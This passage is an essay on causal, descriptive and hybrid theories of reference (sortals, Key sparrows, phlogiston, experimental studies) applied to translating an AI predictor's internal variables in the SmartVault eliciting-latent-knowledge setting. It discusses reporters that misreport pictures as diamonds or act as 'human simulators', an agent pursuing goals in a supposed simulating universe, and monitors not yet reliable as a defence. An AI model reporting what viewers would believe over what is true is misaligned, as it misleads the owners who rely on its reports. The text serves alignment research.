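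One of their examples also shows that a neuron can have a clear function without standing for a particular thing. A neuron in the model Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the topic is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. If the neuron's function is to promote a word, that function is easy to state. But the word names a program in one case and a person in the other, so the neuron seems to be a counterpart of the name rather than of either thing named.

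Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For a concept as broad as harmful text, a function of many activations may be a better candidate for the variable that represents it than any neuron people can readily describe.

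### Turning activity into text

A translator may not need a list of variables. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now favours work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Full explanation has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity directly into text are showing promise. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

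A tool of this kind can respond to patterns spread across the whole network, so it can work even if "diamond" has no single internal counterpart. But in SmartVault terms the tool is a reporter, and its word "diamond" can refer to diamonds whether it draws on what the predictor has computed about the stone or on what a viewer would believe. To find out which, someone would have to test the tool in cases where the two differ and the truth about the stone is known from another source.

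## What happens when the sortal is false

In the four-variable example, the hybrid rule picked the right function because its sortal was true of the stone. But people are sometimes wrong about what sort of thing they are naming. Critics argue that the hybrid theory then has the same fault Kripke found in descriptivism. If "Peano" refers to Peano even when most of what people believe about him is false, "cat" should presumably still refer to cats even if people are wrong to think cats are animals.

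### The inherited-error argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A grounding succeeds only if the namer's sortal is true of the thing or kind named.
2. Namers are sometimes wrong about what sort of thing is in front of them.
3. In some of these cases, the word refers to the thing anyway.

The first premise is part of the hybrid theory. If the other two are also true, the theory seems to imply that some words are empty when they are not. Like descriptivism, it would make reference depend on a belief that may be false.

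The argument has a gap, because only one of a namer's beliefs serves as the sortal, and mistakes in the others don't prevent the name from referring. The second premise therefore has to be that some namers are wrong in the belief that serves as the sortal. This is hard to show, because the sortal may be tacit.

Even if the argument succeeds, it is a weaker objection to the hybrid theory than the Peano case is to descriptivism, because only the people who ground a word need the sortal.

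### Magnets and whales

Reinikainen supports the third premise with an example from Richard Miller. Medieval European natural scientists were very much mistaken about the underlying nature of magnets, but Miller thinks they could surely refer to magnets, because otherwise they couldn't have been mistaken about them.

The example shows that people can name a kind without understanding its nature, but Devitt and Sterelny never required that understanding. If the people who introduced the word thought of magnets as a kind of stone, their sortal was true, since natural magnets are pieces of a mineral. They were wrong about why these stones attract iron.

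Whales may not be a better example, because the sailors who thought whales were fish may only have used the word "fish" more broadly than we do. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Brian Porter say it is fairly clear that the ordinary word covered whales before the twentieth century, as it does in *Moby Dick*. John Dupré, whom they cite, argues that people later stopped using it this way because they misread the science. If the word did cover whales, it was true of them as the sailors used it, and it could have served as their sortal.

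### Cats that are not animals

Putnam's cat example is harder to explain away. Suppose that all the creatures people call cats turn out to be automata or, in Kripke's version, a species of demon. Kripke is inclined to say that cats have turned out not to be animals, rather than that there are no cats. Putnam agrees. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, quote a similar case from Kripke about gold. Kripke doubts that, if scientists found that gold was not really a metal, newspapers would announce that gold does not exist.

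In these cases people are wrong about the category a hybrid theorist would most naturally choose as the sortal. If people named cats under the sortal "animal species", and the things they named turned out not to be animals, the theory implies that there have never been any cats. Kripke avoids this by saying that the original concept of a cat is "that kind of thing", where typical examples identify the kind. But as a sortal, "that kind of thing" is trivial. It would be true of demons and automata, and it leaves open whether the word stands for cats, felines or mammals. So the hybrid theorist has to choose between a sortal that might be false and one that doesn't solve the qua problem.

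Not everyone shares Kripke's inclination. Braisby and colleagues describe an objection by John Canfield, who imagines that tigers turn out to have a very different nature from what people supposed. Canfield allows that people might say they had been wrong about tigers, but they could also say that there are no tigers, and that the man-eaters of the jungle and the tiger William Blake wrote about were an incredible illusion. Both remarks seem natural because someone might use "tiger" for those particular creatures, whatever they are, or for striped, four-legged felines.

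### Robots in the Florida Keys

Thomasson describes a case in which a word seems to refer to nothing. Ornithologists coin the term "Key sparrow" for what they take to be a new race of sparrows living in the Florida Keys. They later discover that all the supposed sparrows were sophisticated robots that a birdwatcher had planted. Thomasson thinks we would say that there are no Key sparrows, rather than that Key sparrows are robots.

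Deutsch can accept this verdict, because a purely causal theory still allows people to fix the reference of some words by description, and "Key sparrow" may be one of them. But Deutsch also holds that Adam's new word for the elephant would have referred even if the creature had been a robot. Reinikainen objects that the two cases look very similar, since Adam also intended to name a species of animal. Without an independent test of which words depend on a description, Deutsch risks classifying each case by whichever answer seems right.

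Reinikainen thinks "Key sparrow" refers to the robots. The ornithologists failed to name a race of sparrows but accidentally named a kind of robot. People can fail at what they intend and still succeed at something they didn't intend. Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists might keep using the word for the robots once they knew the truth.

But the ornithologists' later use of the word can't settle the matter. If they keep it, a hybrid theorist can say that they have reintroduced it under the sortal "robot". The two views differ about statements made before the discovery. Suppose an ornithologist had written that there were forty Key sparrows on an island, when there were forty robots. The statement was true if Reinikainen is right, although it would have misled everyone who read it, and untrue if Thomasson is right, although the count was accurate.

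The name may influence people's judgement because it contains the word "sparrow". A fairer comparison with "cat" would use an invented name that doesn't mention a category. People would also have more reason to keep "cat", an old word with many everyday uses, than a word ornithologists had coined recently.

Reinikainen agrees that some ordinary words, such as "witch", refer to nothing, but denies that a false description is always the reason. If the people called witches had really had strange powers, but from Martian technology rather than the Devil, we might say that witches were real and that people had misunderstood their powers. On Reinikainen's account, "witch" fails because the actual victims of witch trials shared no underlying property that made them a distinct kind. The robots do have such a property, since they share a maker, a design and a function. But Reinikainen does not know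 how much similarity is enough, and warns against relying too heavily on thought experiments like these.

In a related objection, Julian Dodd reads the theory as requiring a word's referent to fit a template. Thomasson (2025) replies in *The Ontology of Art* that this confuses the theory with traditional descriptivism, which may use any feature people associate with a word. Thomasson's conditions cover only basic matters, such as what it takes for things of a kind to exist or to remain the same thing. Because these conditions are rules for using the word, speakers could not all be massively wrong about them. For example, no philosopher could discover that paintings are not things people can hang on walls.

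This reply is more convincing for paintings than for sparrows. Whether something in a tree is a bird is an ordinary question of fact, and the ornithologists got it wrong. If the rules for "Key sparrow" require its samples to be birds, the samples still have to meet a condition, even if it is a rule rather than a belief.

### Weaker sortals and later groundings

A hybrid theorist can try to avoid the problem by choosing a weaker sortal. "Animal" is true of whales whether or not they are fish, and "thing that moves by itself" is true of cats even if they are robots. The cost is that a weaker sortal may leave more candidates. As before, let S be the set of samples. The candidates that a sortal F leaves are:

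C(F) = {K : S ⊆ K and F is true of K}

If G is a weaker sortal, meaning that G is true of everything F is true of, then:

C(F) ⊆ C(G)

Weakening the sortal therefore never removes a candidate. It can give a referent to a word that would otherwise have none, but it can also make a word ambiguous when it previously had a single referent. For example, "thing that moves by itself" is true of cats, felines and mammals alike, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

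The theory could instead replace a false sortal with the most specific true one that the namer also applies to the thing. A namer who thinks of something as a cat usually also thinks of it as an animal and as a material object. In Yang's example of the man who thinks he sees a black cat, this gives the right answer if the thing is a raccoon, because the sortal becomes "animal". If the thing is a flowerpot, however, the sortal becomes "material object" and the name refers to the flowerpot, whereas Yang thinks it refers to nothing.

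So there must be a limit to how far the sortal can be weakened. For "Key sparrow", Thomasson puts the limit somewhere before "robot", while Reinikainen denies that ordinary words need one. A hybrid theorist who sets the limit by asking whether the word seems to refer faces the same criticism that Reinikainen makes of Deutsch. The theory could then fit any judgement about any case, so no case would be evidence for it.

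Another reply relies on later groundings. After people learn that cats are robots, they will keep using the word "cat" around them while thinking of them as robots. These groundings have a true sortal, so "cat" will soon refer to the robots. This explains why people would keep the word, but Kripke and Putnam also hold that "cat" referred to these creatures all along. On the regrounding account, the word referred to nothing until the discovery, so earlier statements such as "The cat is asleep" were not true. The many earlier groundings would not help, because each used the same false sortal.

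A third option is to give up the requirement that the sortal be true. "The woman in the red coat" can direct a listener's attention to the right person even if her coat is orange. Similarly, the thought "animal species" might direct a new word to the whole creature and others of its narrow kind, even if the creature is a robot. The sortal would still help to make reference determinate. But the theory would lose one of its two main attractions, because it could no longer explain why "baublehead", Thomasson's word for a fish that wasn't there, refers to nothing.

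### Three results of a false sortal

A false sortal may leave a translator with no candidate, one wrong candidate, or several wrong candidates, depending on what else in the predictor's model fits the sortal.

The four-variable model of the vault can show the difference. Before applying a sortal, the translator has two candidates: "A and B", which depends on the stone, and "A and C", which depends on the camera image. The table gives the results for the model's 16 states, assuming the reporter answers only when the remaining candidates agree.

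| Sortal for "diamond" | Candidates left | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "A and B", "A and C" | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Stone (true) | "A and B" | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture (false) | "A and C" | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Plant (false) | none | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The sortals "plant" and "picture" are both false, but "picture" is more dangerous. With "plant", the reporter can't answer any questions, so the owner knows that something has gone wrong. With "picture", it answers every question and is wrong in exactly the four states where it would have held back without a sortal. It reports glass as diamond in two of them and diamond as glass in the other two. Because only one candidate is left, the owner sees no disagreement that would reveal these errors.

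The model needs one more variable for a false sortal to leave several candidates. This variable, E, represents whether the owner's screen shows a diamond. In training, the stone, the camera's recording and the screen always match, so a translator that considers only functions of two variables has a third candidate, "A and E". The sortal "picture" removes "A and B" but keeps the other two. The reporter is now right in 20 of the 32 states, wrong in 4 and silent in 8. It is silent when the recording and the screen differ, and wrong when both misreport a stone on the pedestal in the same way. The remaining candidates can agree and still be wrong, because the false sortal has removed the correct one.

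To call "A and C" wrong, we need independent evidence of what "diamond" means, such as the fact that people stop calling a stone a diamond when they learn it is glass. If the people who introduced the word had been naming a kind of picture, "A and C" would be the correct translation. In practice, the false sortal might come from the translator, who has to guess at a thought the namers may never have expressed.

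### An agent that needs indivisible atoms

A reporter that finds no candidate for a term can report that to its owner, but a system that acts on its instructions may keep acting even when one of its terms refers to nothing. One version of Yudkowsky's diamond-making system has unlimited computing power but can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. In effect, its sortal for carbon is "indivisible atom", which is false of real carbon atoms because they have parts.

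When this agent sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation available to it is that it lives inside an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what its camera shows. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious what the agent would do, but it would have no reason to make diamond in the world we know.

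Yudkowsky notes that an agent would behave in exactly the same way if it could believe in nuclear physics but gave the same value to every outcome in a nuclear universe. Suppose that this value is zero, and that the agent gives a tiny probability ε to the possibility that carbon atoms are indivisible after all. The expected value of an action a is then:

V(a) = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × D(a)

Here D(a) is the amount of diamond the agent expects from the action if carbon atoms are indivisible. Since ε is the same for every action, the best action is the one with the largest D(a), even if ε is one in a trillion. The agent's choices therefore depend entirely on a possibility it considers almost certainly false.

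When physicists found that atoms have parts, they continued to call them atoms and concluded that atoms are divisible. They gave up part of how they had defined a kind without deciding that the kind did not exist. This is imperfect evidence against the hybrid theory, because nobody had introduced the word "atom" by looking at one. But Yudkowsky would want the agent to react the same way, by taking "carbon atom" to mean an atom whose nucleus has six protons. He knew of no general formula that would produce this behaviour.

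A more realistic system would probably face the problem before discovering any new physics. Yudkowsky expects it to first find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and an instruction written for the old representation could then have nothing to apply to.

### Experiments on robot cats

Philosophers' arguments about cats and Key sparrows depend on what people would say, so psychologists and philosophers have tested people's judgments. Braisby and colleagues gave 28 students stories about seven kinds, including cats, gold, lemons and oaks. In one story, scientists discover that all cats, including the student's pet Tibby, are robots controlled from Mars. The students then judged several statements true or false. A second experiment repeated the test with 37 students and randomized the order of the stories.

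Averaged over the seven kinds, students accepted statements like "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" in 87% of cases in the first experiment and 90% in the second. This supports Kripke and Putnam and counts against a hybrid theory with "mammal" or "animal" as the sortal for "cat". However, students also accepted statements like "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars" in 38% of cases in the first experiment and 23% in the second. They gave both answers that Kripke and Putnam would expect in only 58% of cases in the first experiment and 76% in the second.

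In another story, only Tibby is a robot and other cats are mammals, so Kripke and Putnam would expect people to say that Tibby is not a cat. Yet about half of the answers in each experiment accepted that the individual belonged to the kind. Some students may therefore have called the robots cats because they looked and behaved like cats, rather than because the word had always referred to them. But acceptance rose to about 90% when the discovery was about the whole kind, which suggests that the scope of the discovery also matters.

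When the whole kind turned out to be different, many students contradicted themselves. They gave the same answer to both statements about Tibby, or to the matching pair for another kind, in 31% of cases in the first experiment and 15% in the second. Most of those asked said that answering this way was inconsistent. Braisby and colleagues explain the contradictions by supposing that "cat" can change its sense between sentences. Devitt and Porter suspect that the story is too fantastical for people to judge reliably.

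### The catoblepas

Devitt and Porter expected that a better test would vindicate the causal theory. In their story, adapted from an earlier study, medieval biologists describe a bull-like animal called the "catoblepas", with scales on its back, poisonous breath and a head so heavy that it always hangs down. Historians then discover that the biologists had seen wildebeests and misdescribed them.

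In the first experiment, 80 people wrote what history of science textbooks should say about catoblepas. This let them use the word in their own way instead of judging someone else's sentence. Of the 53 usable answers, 30 treated catoblepas as real animals and 23 implied that they had never existed, a split not significantly different from chance.

Devitt and Porter then asked another 80 people to judge one statement each, and excluded two for failing an attention check. Of the 38 who read that catoblepas were real animals that people had falsely described, 34 said this was true. Of the 40 who read that catoblepas did not really exist, 33 said that was true. Average confidence in both groups was above 8 out of 10.

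In the last experiment, 62 of the 102 participants judged the statement that catoblepas existed and the statement that they didn't, one after the other. Half of them contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both. The other 40 participants saw the two statements together and could choose either or both. Twenty-two chose only the statement that catoblepas existed, 16 chose only the statement that they didn't, and 2 chose both.

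Devitt and Porter blame their own test for much of this. The participants had never seen "catoblepas" before, so each had to guess what the experimenters meant by it. Devitt and Porter still count the results as indirect evidence that both descriptions and causal history help determine what ordinary words for kinds refer to, since people would probably give a new word the sort of meaning that familiar ones have.

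The experiments provide less evidence about false sortals. Wildebeests are not bulls and have no scales, but they are animals. If the sortal was "animal", Devitt and Sterelny's theory implies, like the causal theory, that catoblepas are wildebeests. Only a narrower sortal such as "bull" would make the grounding fail. Many participants denied that catoblepas existed even though the broad category was right, so the results are a problem for both theories.

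### Hybrid judgements and later studies

*Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (Genone and Lombrozo, 2012) had already reported mixed judgements in two experiments on natural kinds and nominal kinds (those defined by convention). Both causal and descriptive information affected what participants took a concept to refer to, with no reliable difference between the two types of kind. The same individuals used both, so the results can't be explained by a mix of pure causal theorists and pure descriptivists.

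Genone and Lombrozo suggest a hybrid theory, but their evidence doesn't specifically support Devitt and Sterelny's, in which a description matters only when someone grounds a word. In the version that Devitt and Porter test, descriptions and causal history both help determine what each use of a word refers to, and if they pick out different things, there may be no fact about which is the referent.

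Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, use similar evidence to argue instead that a word for a natural kind has a causal meaning in some conversations and a descriptive one in others. Martí (2015), in *General Terms, Hybrid Theories and Ambiguity*, points out that the two groups treat the meanings of such words entirely differently, although both appeal to variation in people's judgements. Devitt and Porter doubt that the words are ambiguous, because speakers show no sign of knowing two meanings. In an earlier experiment, only 17% of participants chose the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no".

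Later studies used familiar words. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) describes three experiments in which people considered both appearance and underlying nature when deciding whether something belonged to a kind. Their judgements also varied by degree, depending on how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. Devitt and Porter describe one story about a planet where H2O is a greenish solid at temperatures up to about 800°C. A hybrid theorist could say that this is not water because the sortal "liquid" is false of it. Devitt and Porter's explanation is instead that a substance that behaves so differently probably doesn't have the same underlying nature as water, even if its molecules have the same formula.

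*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) presented 600 people with new samples that looked exactly like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure. The results did not confirm that the terms are ambiguous and were consistent with deep structure being the only criterion. They need not conflict with the 2019 findings. The 2023 study shows that looking like water is not enough to be water, but because all its samples looked right, it can't show whether something with the right structure could be water without looking like it.

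Expertise also affects people's judgements. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) compared chemists with laypeople in five preregistered experiments with Italian participants. Chemical composition mattered to the chemists when they decided what counts as water, and they had partly built H2O into their concept of it. But Cohnitz and Haukioja caution in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts* that it is far from clear which kinds of variation in how people apply such words matter for theories of their concepts. Two people may disagree about whether something is water because they have different beliefs, even if the same rule determines what their word refers to.

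### Words that follow different rules

Devitt and Porter conclude that no single theory is likely to be true of all words for natural kinds. They suggest that biologists use "echidna" with a purely causal meaning, because biologists want to name whatever underlying nature explains the animals' features. "Predator" probably has a descriptive meaning, since being a predator is simply preying on other animals. Ordinary speakers may use "water" and "salmon" in a hybrid way, because they have both practical and explanatory interests in them.

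If this is right, the inherited-error argument refutes only the claim that the hybrid theory applies to every word. "Cat" might refer to cats whatever sort of thing they turn out to be, while "Key sparrow" might refer only if its samples are birds. But this answer helps only if we can tell independently which words follow which rule. Devitt and Porter recommend testing a wide variety of words that participants already know, in realistic situations, without assuming that they all work alike.

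What a single word applies to may still vary with the purpose of the conversation. Devitt and Porter single out an experiment by Tobia, Newman and Knobe about a fish that scientists created by modifying salmon genes. Participants were more inclined to count it as salmon in a legal context than in a scientific one.

A translator therefore can't assume that one rule, or one sortal, fits every use of "diamond". It could ask the owner what to say if the thing in the vault turned out not to be a stone: that there had never been a diamond there, or that the diamond was not a stone. Since people often accept whichever statement they read first, it should ask with the statements in both orders. If the owner accepts both, the translator has not found a sortal it can rely on.

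## Describing a causal role in place of a category

A medieval scholar with no idea what sort of thing a magnet was could still say that it attracted iron. Several philosophers have built hybrid theories on descriptions of what the referent does, which leave its category open. If the cat that hunts in a barn turns out to be a robot, "catches mice" is still true of it even though "animal" is false. So these theories are less vulnerable to the inherited-error argument, although people can also be wrong about what a thing does.

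### Causal powers

Sterelny's 1983 paper on the qua problem already contained a theory of this kind. As Jutronić describes it, someone who grounds a word for a kind must have in mind some of the sample's causal powers, such as catching mice or eating cockroaches. These powers come from an underlying structure that members of the kind share. The namer must also be able to tell members of the kind from other things fairly reliably. Sterelny treats this ability as know-how, much like recognising a shape.

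Neither requirement determines how broad the kind is. Richard Miller objects that someone who can pick out kangaroos is also picking out hopping marsupials, speedy herbivores and tourist attractions. Jutronić adds that a cat has causal powers both as a cat and as an animal, and that the theory doesn't explain how the namer picks one. The description "catches mice" rules out cows but not owls or weasels.

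### A common constituent of the causes

In 2000, Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed a more elaborate theory that uses several properties at once. Schloeder quotes their definition in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* In their theory, people associate a word with a range of samples and foils (things the word does not apply to) and a list of properties. Every sample has all the properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The word refers to whatever has the inner constitution that is part of the total cause of each property in each sample and that no foil has.

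A total cause is everything that contributes to an effect. A gold ring bends because of how its atoms hold together, but also because somebody is pressing on it. Brigandt, in *Biological Kinds and the Causal Theory of Reference*, explains why the referent can't be the total cause. Anything with the total cause of a property must have the property, so gold could then never be brittle. Stanford and Kitcher need only the part that the total causes have in common. If T(s, φ) is the set of factors in the total cause of sample s having property φ, the candidates are:

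⋂ T(s, φ), taken over every sample s and every property φ

Properties that also occur in a foil (a contrasting sample) are then excluded. For gold, this leaves the atomic number 79, which helps explain why gold is soft and can be drawn into wire.

Namers only conjecture that there is a common constituent, and they don't need to know what it is. If there isn't one, the word fails to refer. Reinikainen points out that this is still a hybrid theory, because the description has to be true and informative even though it concerns causes.

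In a predictor that works like a Bayes net, a translator could look for common constituents by following the arrows backwards from several observed results. Suppose the SmartVault tests stones in three ways, and diamonds pass every test:

| Result | Variables that lead to it |
|---|---|
| The stone sparkles on camera | carbon lattice, lamp, camera |
| The stone scratches glass | carbon lattice, robot arm |
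| The stone has the right density | carbon lattice, scales |

Only the carbon lattice occurs in every row. Two of the tests don't use the camera, so the rule excludes it, as the sortal "stone" did in the four-variable model. This depends on the tests reaching the stone by separate routes. If all three results appear on one screen, and the translator traces the causes of what the screen shows, the screen is a common cause as well.

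The table leaves out some other common causes. One is containing carbon, but graphite contains carbon too, so using graphite as a foil rules that out. Another is the jeweller who sold the stone, since without the sale there would have been no stone to test. A glass copy from the same shop would rule out the jeweller. Without such foils, the translator has to rely on the phrase "inner constitution", which limits the search to what the thing is made of. The phrase is more abstract than "animal" or "stone", but it still restricts what sort of thing the word can stand for.

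The rule may even help settle whether "diamond" covers a stone of pure carbon-12, which the categories "stone" and "crystal" could not. Such a stone is about 0.1% less dense than a natural diamond, but it scratches glass just as well. The natural mix of isotopes therefore isn't a common cause of all three results, and the word covers both stones. This assumes that a factor is not part of a result's total cause if it makes almost no difference to that result.

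Schloeder doubts that earlier use settles such questions. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that some substances with identical chemical behaviour differed in atomic weight. One of them, Radium G, had a calculated weight of 206.0, while the international list gave 207.1 for lead. Soddy predicted that such products of radioactive decay should count as lead, but also cited a colleague's view that Radium G was a different element that nobody could separate from lead. Chemists spoke both ways for about a decade. Schloeder finds no trace of a debate about which was right, and concludes that the meaning of "lead" had left the choice open.

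If nuclear charge is the common constituent, Stanford and Kitcher's rule implies that Radium G was lead all along. The chemists' silence is weak evidence against this, because they agreed about how the substances behaved and could have thought the wording unimportant even if one choice fitted the existing meaning better.

Brigandt objects that samples, foils and properties do not always determine what a word refers to. Biologists who compare species call two structures homologous if both descend from one structure in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm do. Biologists who study development also apply the word to repeated structures in one body, such as vertebrae. Brigandt denies that the first group excluded vertebrae by using them as foils, because such foils were of no importance to nineteenth-century biologists. On this view, the two meanings differ because one group wants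 to compare species and the other wants to explain how structures develop. If Brigandt is right, a translator would need to know both which things people had labelled and what they wanted the labels for.

### How much the description should include

Nobody can point at an electron. For words like "electron", the namer perceives only some phenomena and has to describe the thing that causes them. Stathis Psillos's *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012) defends a theory for such words, which Hao (2026), in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, summarises as follows:

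R(x) = x causes phenomena Φ, and D(x)

Term t refers to x if and only if R(x).

D(x) describes how x is causally connected with the phenomena. The formula resembles the hybrid rule for names, with this description in place of the sortal.

Psillos considers the most serious problem to be how much to include in the description D(x). A description that includes too much may fit nothing, and one that includes too little may fit the wrong thing or several things. The table shows how this works for three words.

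| Word | Thin description | What fits it | Rich description | What fits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phlogiston | causes burning | oxygen | is part of a fuel and escapes as the fuel burns | nothing |
| dephlogisticated air | makes a candle burn more brightly | oxygen, but also nitrous oxide | absorbs the phlogiston that a candle gives off | nothing |
| electron | leaves tracks in a cloud chamber | electrons, but also other charged particles | is negatively charged and always has a definite position and momentum | nothing |

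How much the description should include differs from word to word. Most philosophers think "phlogiston" refers to nothing, which favours a rich description. But Hao thinks Joseph Priestley referred to oxygen when he called the gas in his jar "dephlogisticated air", even though Priestley believed things burned well in it because it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more. A rich description would make this term refer to nothing too.

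Hao illustrates a further fault of very thin descriptions with an example adapted from Berent Enç. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and gives the name "Snowwhite" to whatever destroyed them. The next morning he finds his teacup broken. Unless he has inferred something about Snowwhite, perhaps from tooth marks on the lettuces, he has no grounds for saying whether Snowwhite broke the cup. Hao concludes that Smith never had a particular thing in mind.

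In reply to the problem of size, Psillos says that scientists generally take care to include enough description to identify the referent, but not so much that a change of theory would leave the word without one. Hao objects that physicists did not manage this with "electron". They firmly associated the word with having a definite position and momentum at all times, and quantum mechanics later showed that nothing has both.

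### The benefit of the doubt

Putnam had proposed a more forgiving rule. He wanted to block what he called the meta-induction, the argument that no scientific terms from fifty or more years ago referred to anything, so current ones will turn out not to refer either. Under his "principle of the benefit of doubt", when a description fits nothing because the speakers had mistaken beliefs, we should assume they would have accepted reasonable reformulations of it. Niels Bohr's early description of electrons was false, but he would have accepted corrections, and later made some himself, so his word "electron" referred to electrons from the start.

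Putnam denied that this principle lets "phlogiston" refer to oxygen, because the reformulation would be unreasonable. Hao objects that Putnam gave no criterion for which reformulations are reasonable. A theory's success can't be the criterion, since the phlogiston theory also had successes. James Ladyman's *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that the phlogiston theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure, and that some of its central terms can count as referring.

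Cummiskey argues in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (1992) that only a theory combining causes with descriptions can account for theoretical terms that fail to refer. According to Hao, Cummiskey holds that a term refers if later work in a successful theory develops and fills in its original rough description. This criterion separates "electron" from "phlogiston", but it can be applied only after the later work has been done.

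The missing criterion also matters for "miasma". Christiano and colleagues would give the word the benefit of the doubt if germs had made the party guests ill, but not if a poisoner had. Putnam's principle can't explain why germs would be a reasonable reformulation of "miasma" and poison would not.

### Adding the experimental conditions

Hao tries to replace approximate truth with exact truth by including in the description the conditions under which scientists observed the phenomena. Robert Nola had made a similar proposal in 1980, in which scientists who introduce a term T believe that all T have a power P, which in circumstances C causes what they observe.

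In Hao's version, D(x) has two parts. The first describes the causal properties by which the referent produces the phenomena, and the second explains how to build the apparatus and where to use it. Scientists cannot know how a future theory will limit their own, but they know how they made their equipment work. People can still follow the instructions left by the early builders of cloud chambers to make one that detects electrons.

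The conditions make some false statements about electrons true. According to the uncertainty principle, the uncertainties in a particle's position and momentum always satisfy:

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2

Suppose a cloud chamber locates an electron to within a tenth of a millimetre. The electron's momentum must then be uncertain by at least 5 × 10⁻³¹ kg m/s. If the electron is moving at a third of the speed of light, that minimum is less than a hundred-millionth of its momentum, far too little for the chamber to reveal. Hao argues that electrons in these conditions appear to have a definite position and momentum, meaning that they do have both according to a higher-level theory that leaves out negligible effects.

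Priestley's case works differently, because no approximate version of his theory is true. In 1774 he focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he judged "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. Hao holds that Priestley's method and the gas's behavior together identified oxygen. Priestley's belief about phlogiston played no part in fixing the reference. The term "phlogiston" still fails to refer, because fuels release nothing in the way the theory required, however carefully one specifies the conditions.

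One of Hao's examples suggests that requiring exact truth is too strict. In 1897 J. J. Thomson described "corpuscles" in cathode rays, and Hao counts among their identifying marks a mass-to-charge ratio about 1,400 times smaller than hydrogen's. The modern figure is about 1,836. Thomson's figure was a measurement error, not an approximation that holds within some range, so it is exactly true only as a report of what his apparatus showed. But if such reports are enough, a chemist could say that burning charcoal appears to give something off, and "phlogiston" would be harder to exclude. Hao could instead rely on the negative charge and a very small ratio, but would then have to decide again how much of the description to include.

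The conditions may also include irrelevant details. If the first cloud chambers were all in the northern hemisphere, the description might include that fact. Hao argues that such details do no harm, because the description only helps the namer have the right thing in mind and doesn't become part of the word's meaning. "Electron" therefore covers electrons everywhere, and later speakers can borrow the word without knowing how the chambers were built.

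### Labelling conditions as experimental context

Developers could keep similar records for the labels they use to train a reporter. For each stone, they might log the lighting, the camera's settings, the time and the result of a check for camera tampering. On Hao's approach, "diamond" might then stand for the kind of thing that, on this pedestal, with this lamp and an untouched camera, bends light to produce a certain sparkle.

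Unlike the labels in the four-variable model, this description can distinguish a diamond from a picture of one, because only the stone bends the light. Since the conditions don't become part of the word's meaning, "diamond" would still refer to the stone after a thief had tampered with the camera.

The log would not be enough without the account of what the stone does to the light, because "the camera was untouched" is true in every training state, whichever function the translator chooses. To apply the rest of the description, the translator must also find the predictor's variables for the lamp and the light. Hao allows a scientist to point at an apparatus instead of describing it, provided the scientist knows how it works. Similarly, the translator could look for these variables by using the log's time stamps to find what the predictor computed when it processed those stones.

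Recorded conditions would also show when two groups used one label for different things. Hao notes that Wolfgang Pauli introduced "neutron" in 1930 for undetected particles from beta decay, a form of radioactivity, while James Chadwick used it in 1932 for the heavy neutral particles in his experiments. Physicists now call Pauli's particles neutrinos. If two sites labelled stones by different tests, a translator could look for a separate variable for each test before merging the labels. But a log contains only what somebody thought to check, and a hidden fault in every camera would make its entries false.

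### Letting a later theory decide

Psillos's earlier theory (1999) required a true description of the properties that make a kind what it is. Antoine Lavoisier's description of oxygen would have failed this requirement, because he thought oxygen was the source of all acids. Iikawa and Sasaki respond in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms* (2024) by letting a later theory supply the description. On their view, a word refers to x if and only if x is the only thing that fits the core causal description that a relevant future theory associates with the word.

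To connect an earlier word with a later one, Iikawa and Sasaki require that the earlier speakers and the later theory share some descriptions, and that the later theory's core description explains why those shared descriptions are true. For example, Lavoisier and modern chemists agree that certain experiments produce oxygen, and modern chemistry explains why they do. A later theory is relevant if the people who hold it are disposed to treat their own word and the earlier one as referring to the same thing.

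Hybrid theories can make what a word referred to in the past depend on a later choice. Eighteenth-century speakers identified gold partly by the fact that it dissolved only in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Platinum also dissolves only in aqua regia. Defenders of hybrid theories argue that if people had later decided to call platinum "gold" too, earlier uses of "gold" would have referred to both metals.

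In 2022 Reinikainen objected to earlier theories of this sort, arguing that later interpreters must be able to get the past wrong. Iikawa and Sasaki answer that interpreters can fail in two ways. Their core description may be false or fit more than one kind, or they may be mistaken about what the earlier speakers believed. For example, if Lavoisier's actual experiment could not have isolated oxygen, modern chemists would be wrong to use it to connect his word with theirs.

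Hao objects instead that the theory doesn't tie a word to the phenomena that led people to introduce it. It therefore treats a term for something found by experiment the same way as a term for a mere hypothesis, and Hao thinks the difference matters. When Murray Gell-Mann proposed quarks in 1964, his word applied only to whatever fitted his theory, and experiments fixed its reference later.

A predictor may have a better theory of diamonds than its owner, but that alone does not qualify its theory to play the part of the later theory. Iikawa and Sasaki's test of relevance applies to speakers who treat two words as standing for the same thing, and a model that only forecasts video has no word to compare with the owner's. A reporter does use the word "diamond", but if its disposition to connect its word with the owner's were enough, a human simulator could make its own translation correct by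 treating "diamond" as a word for what viewers believe they see.

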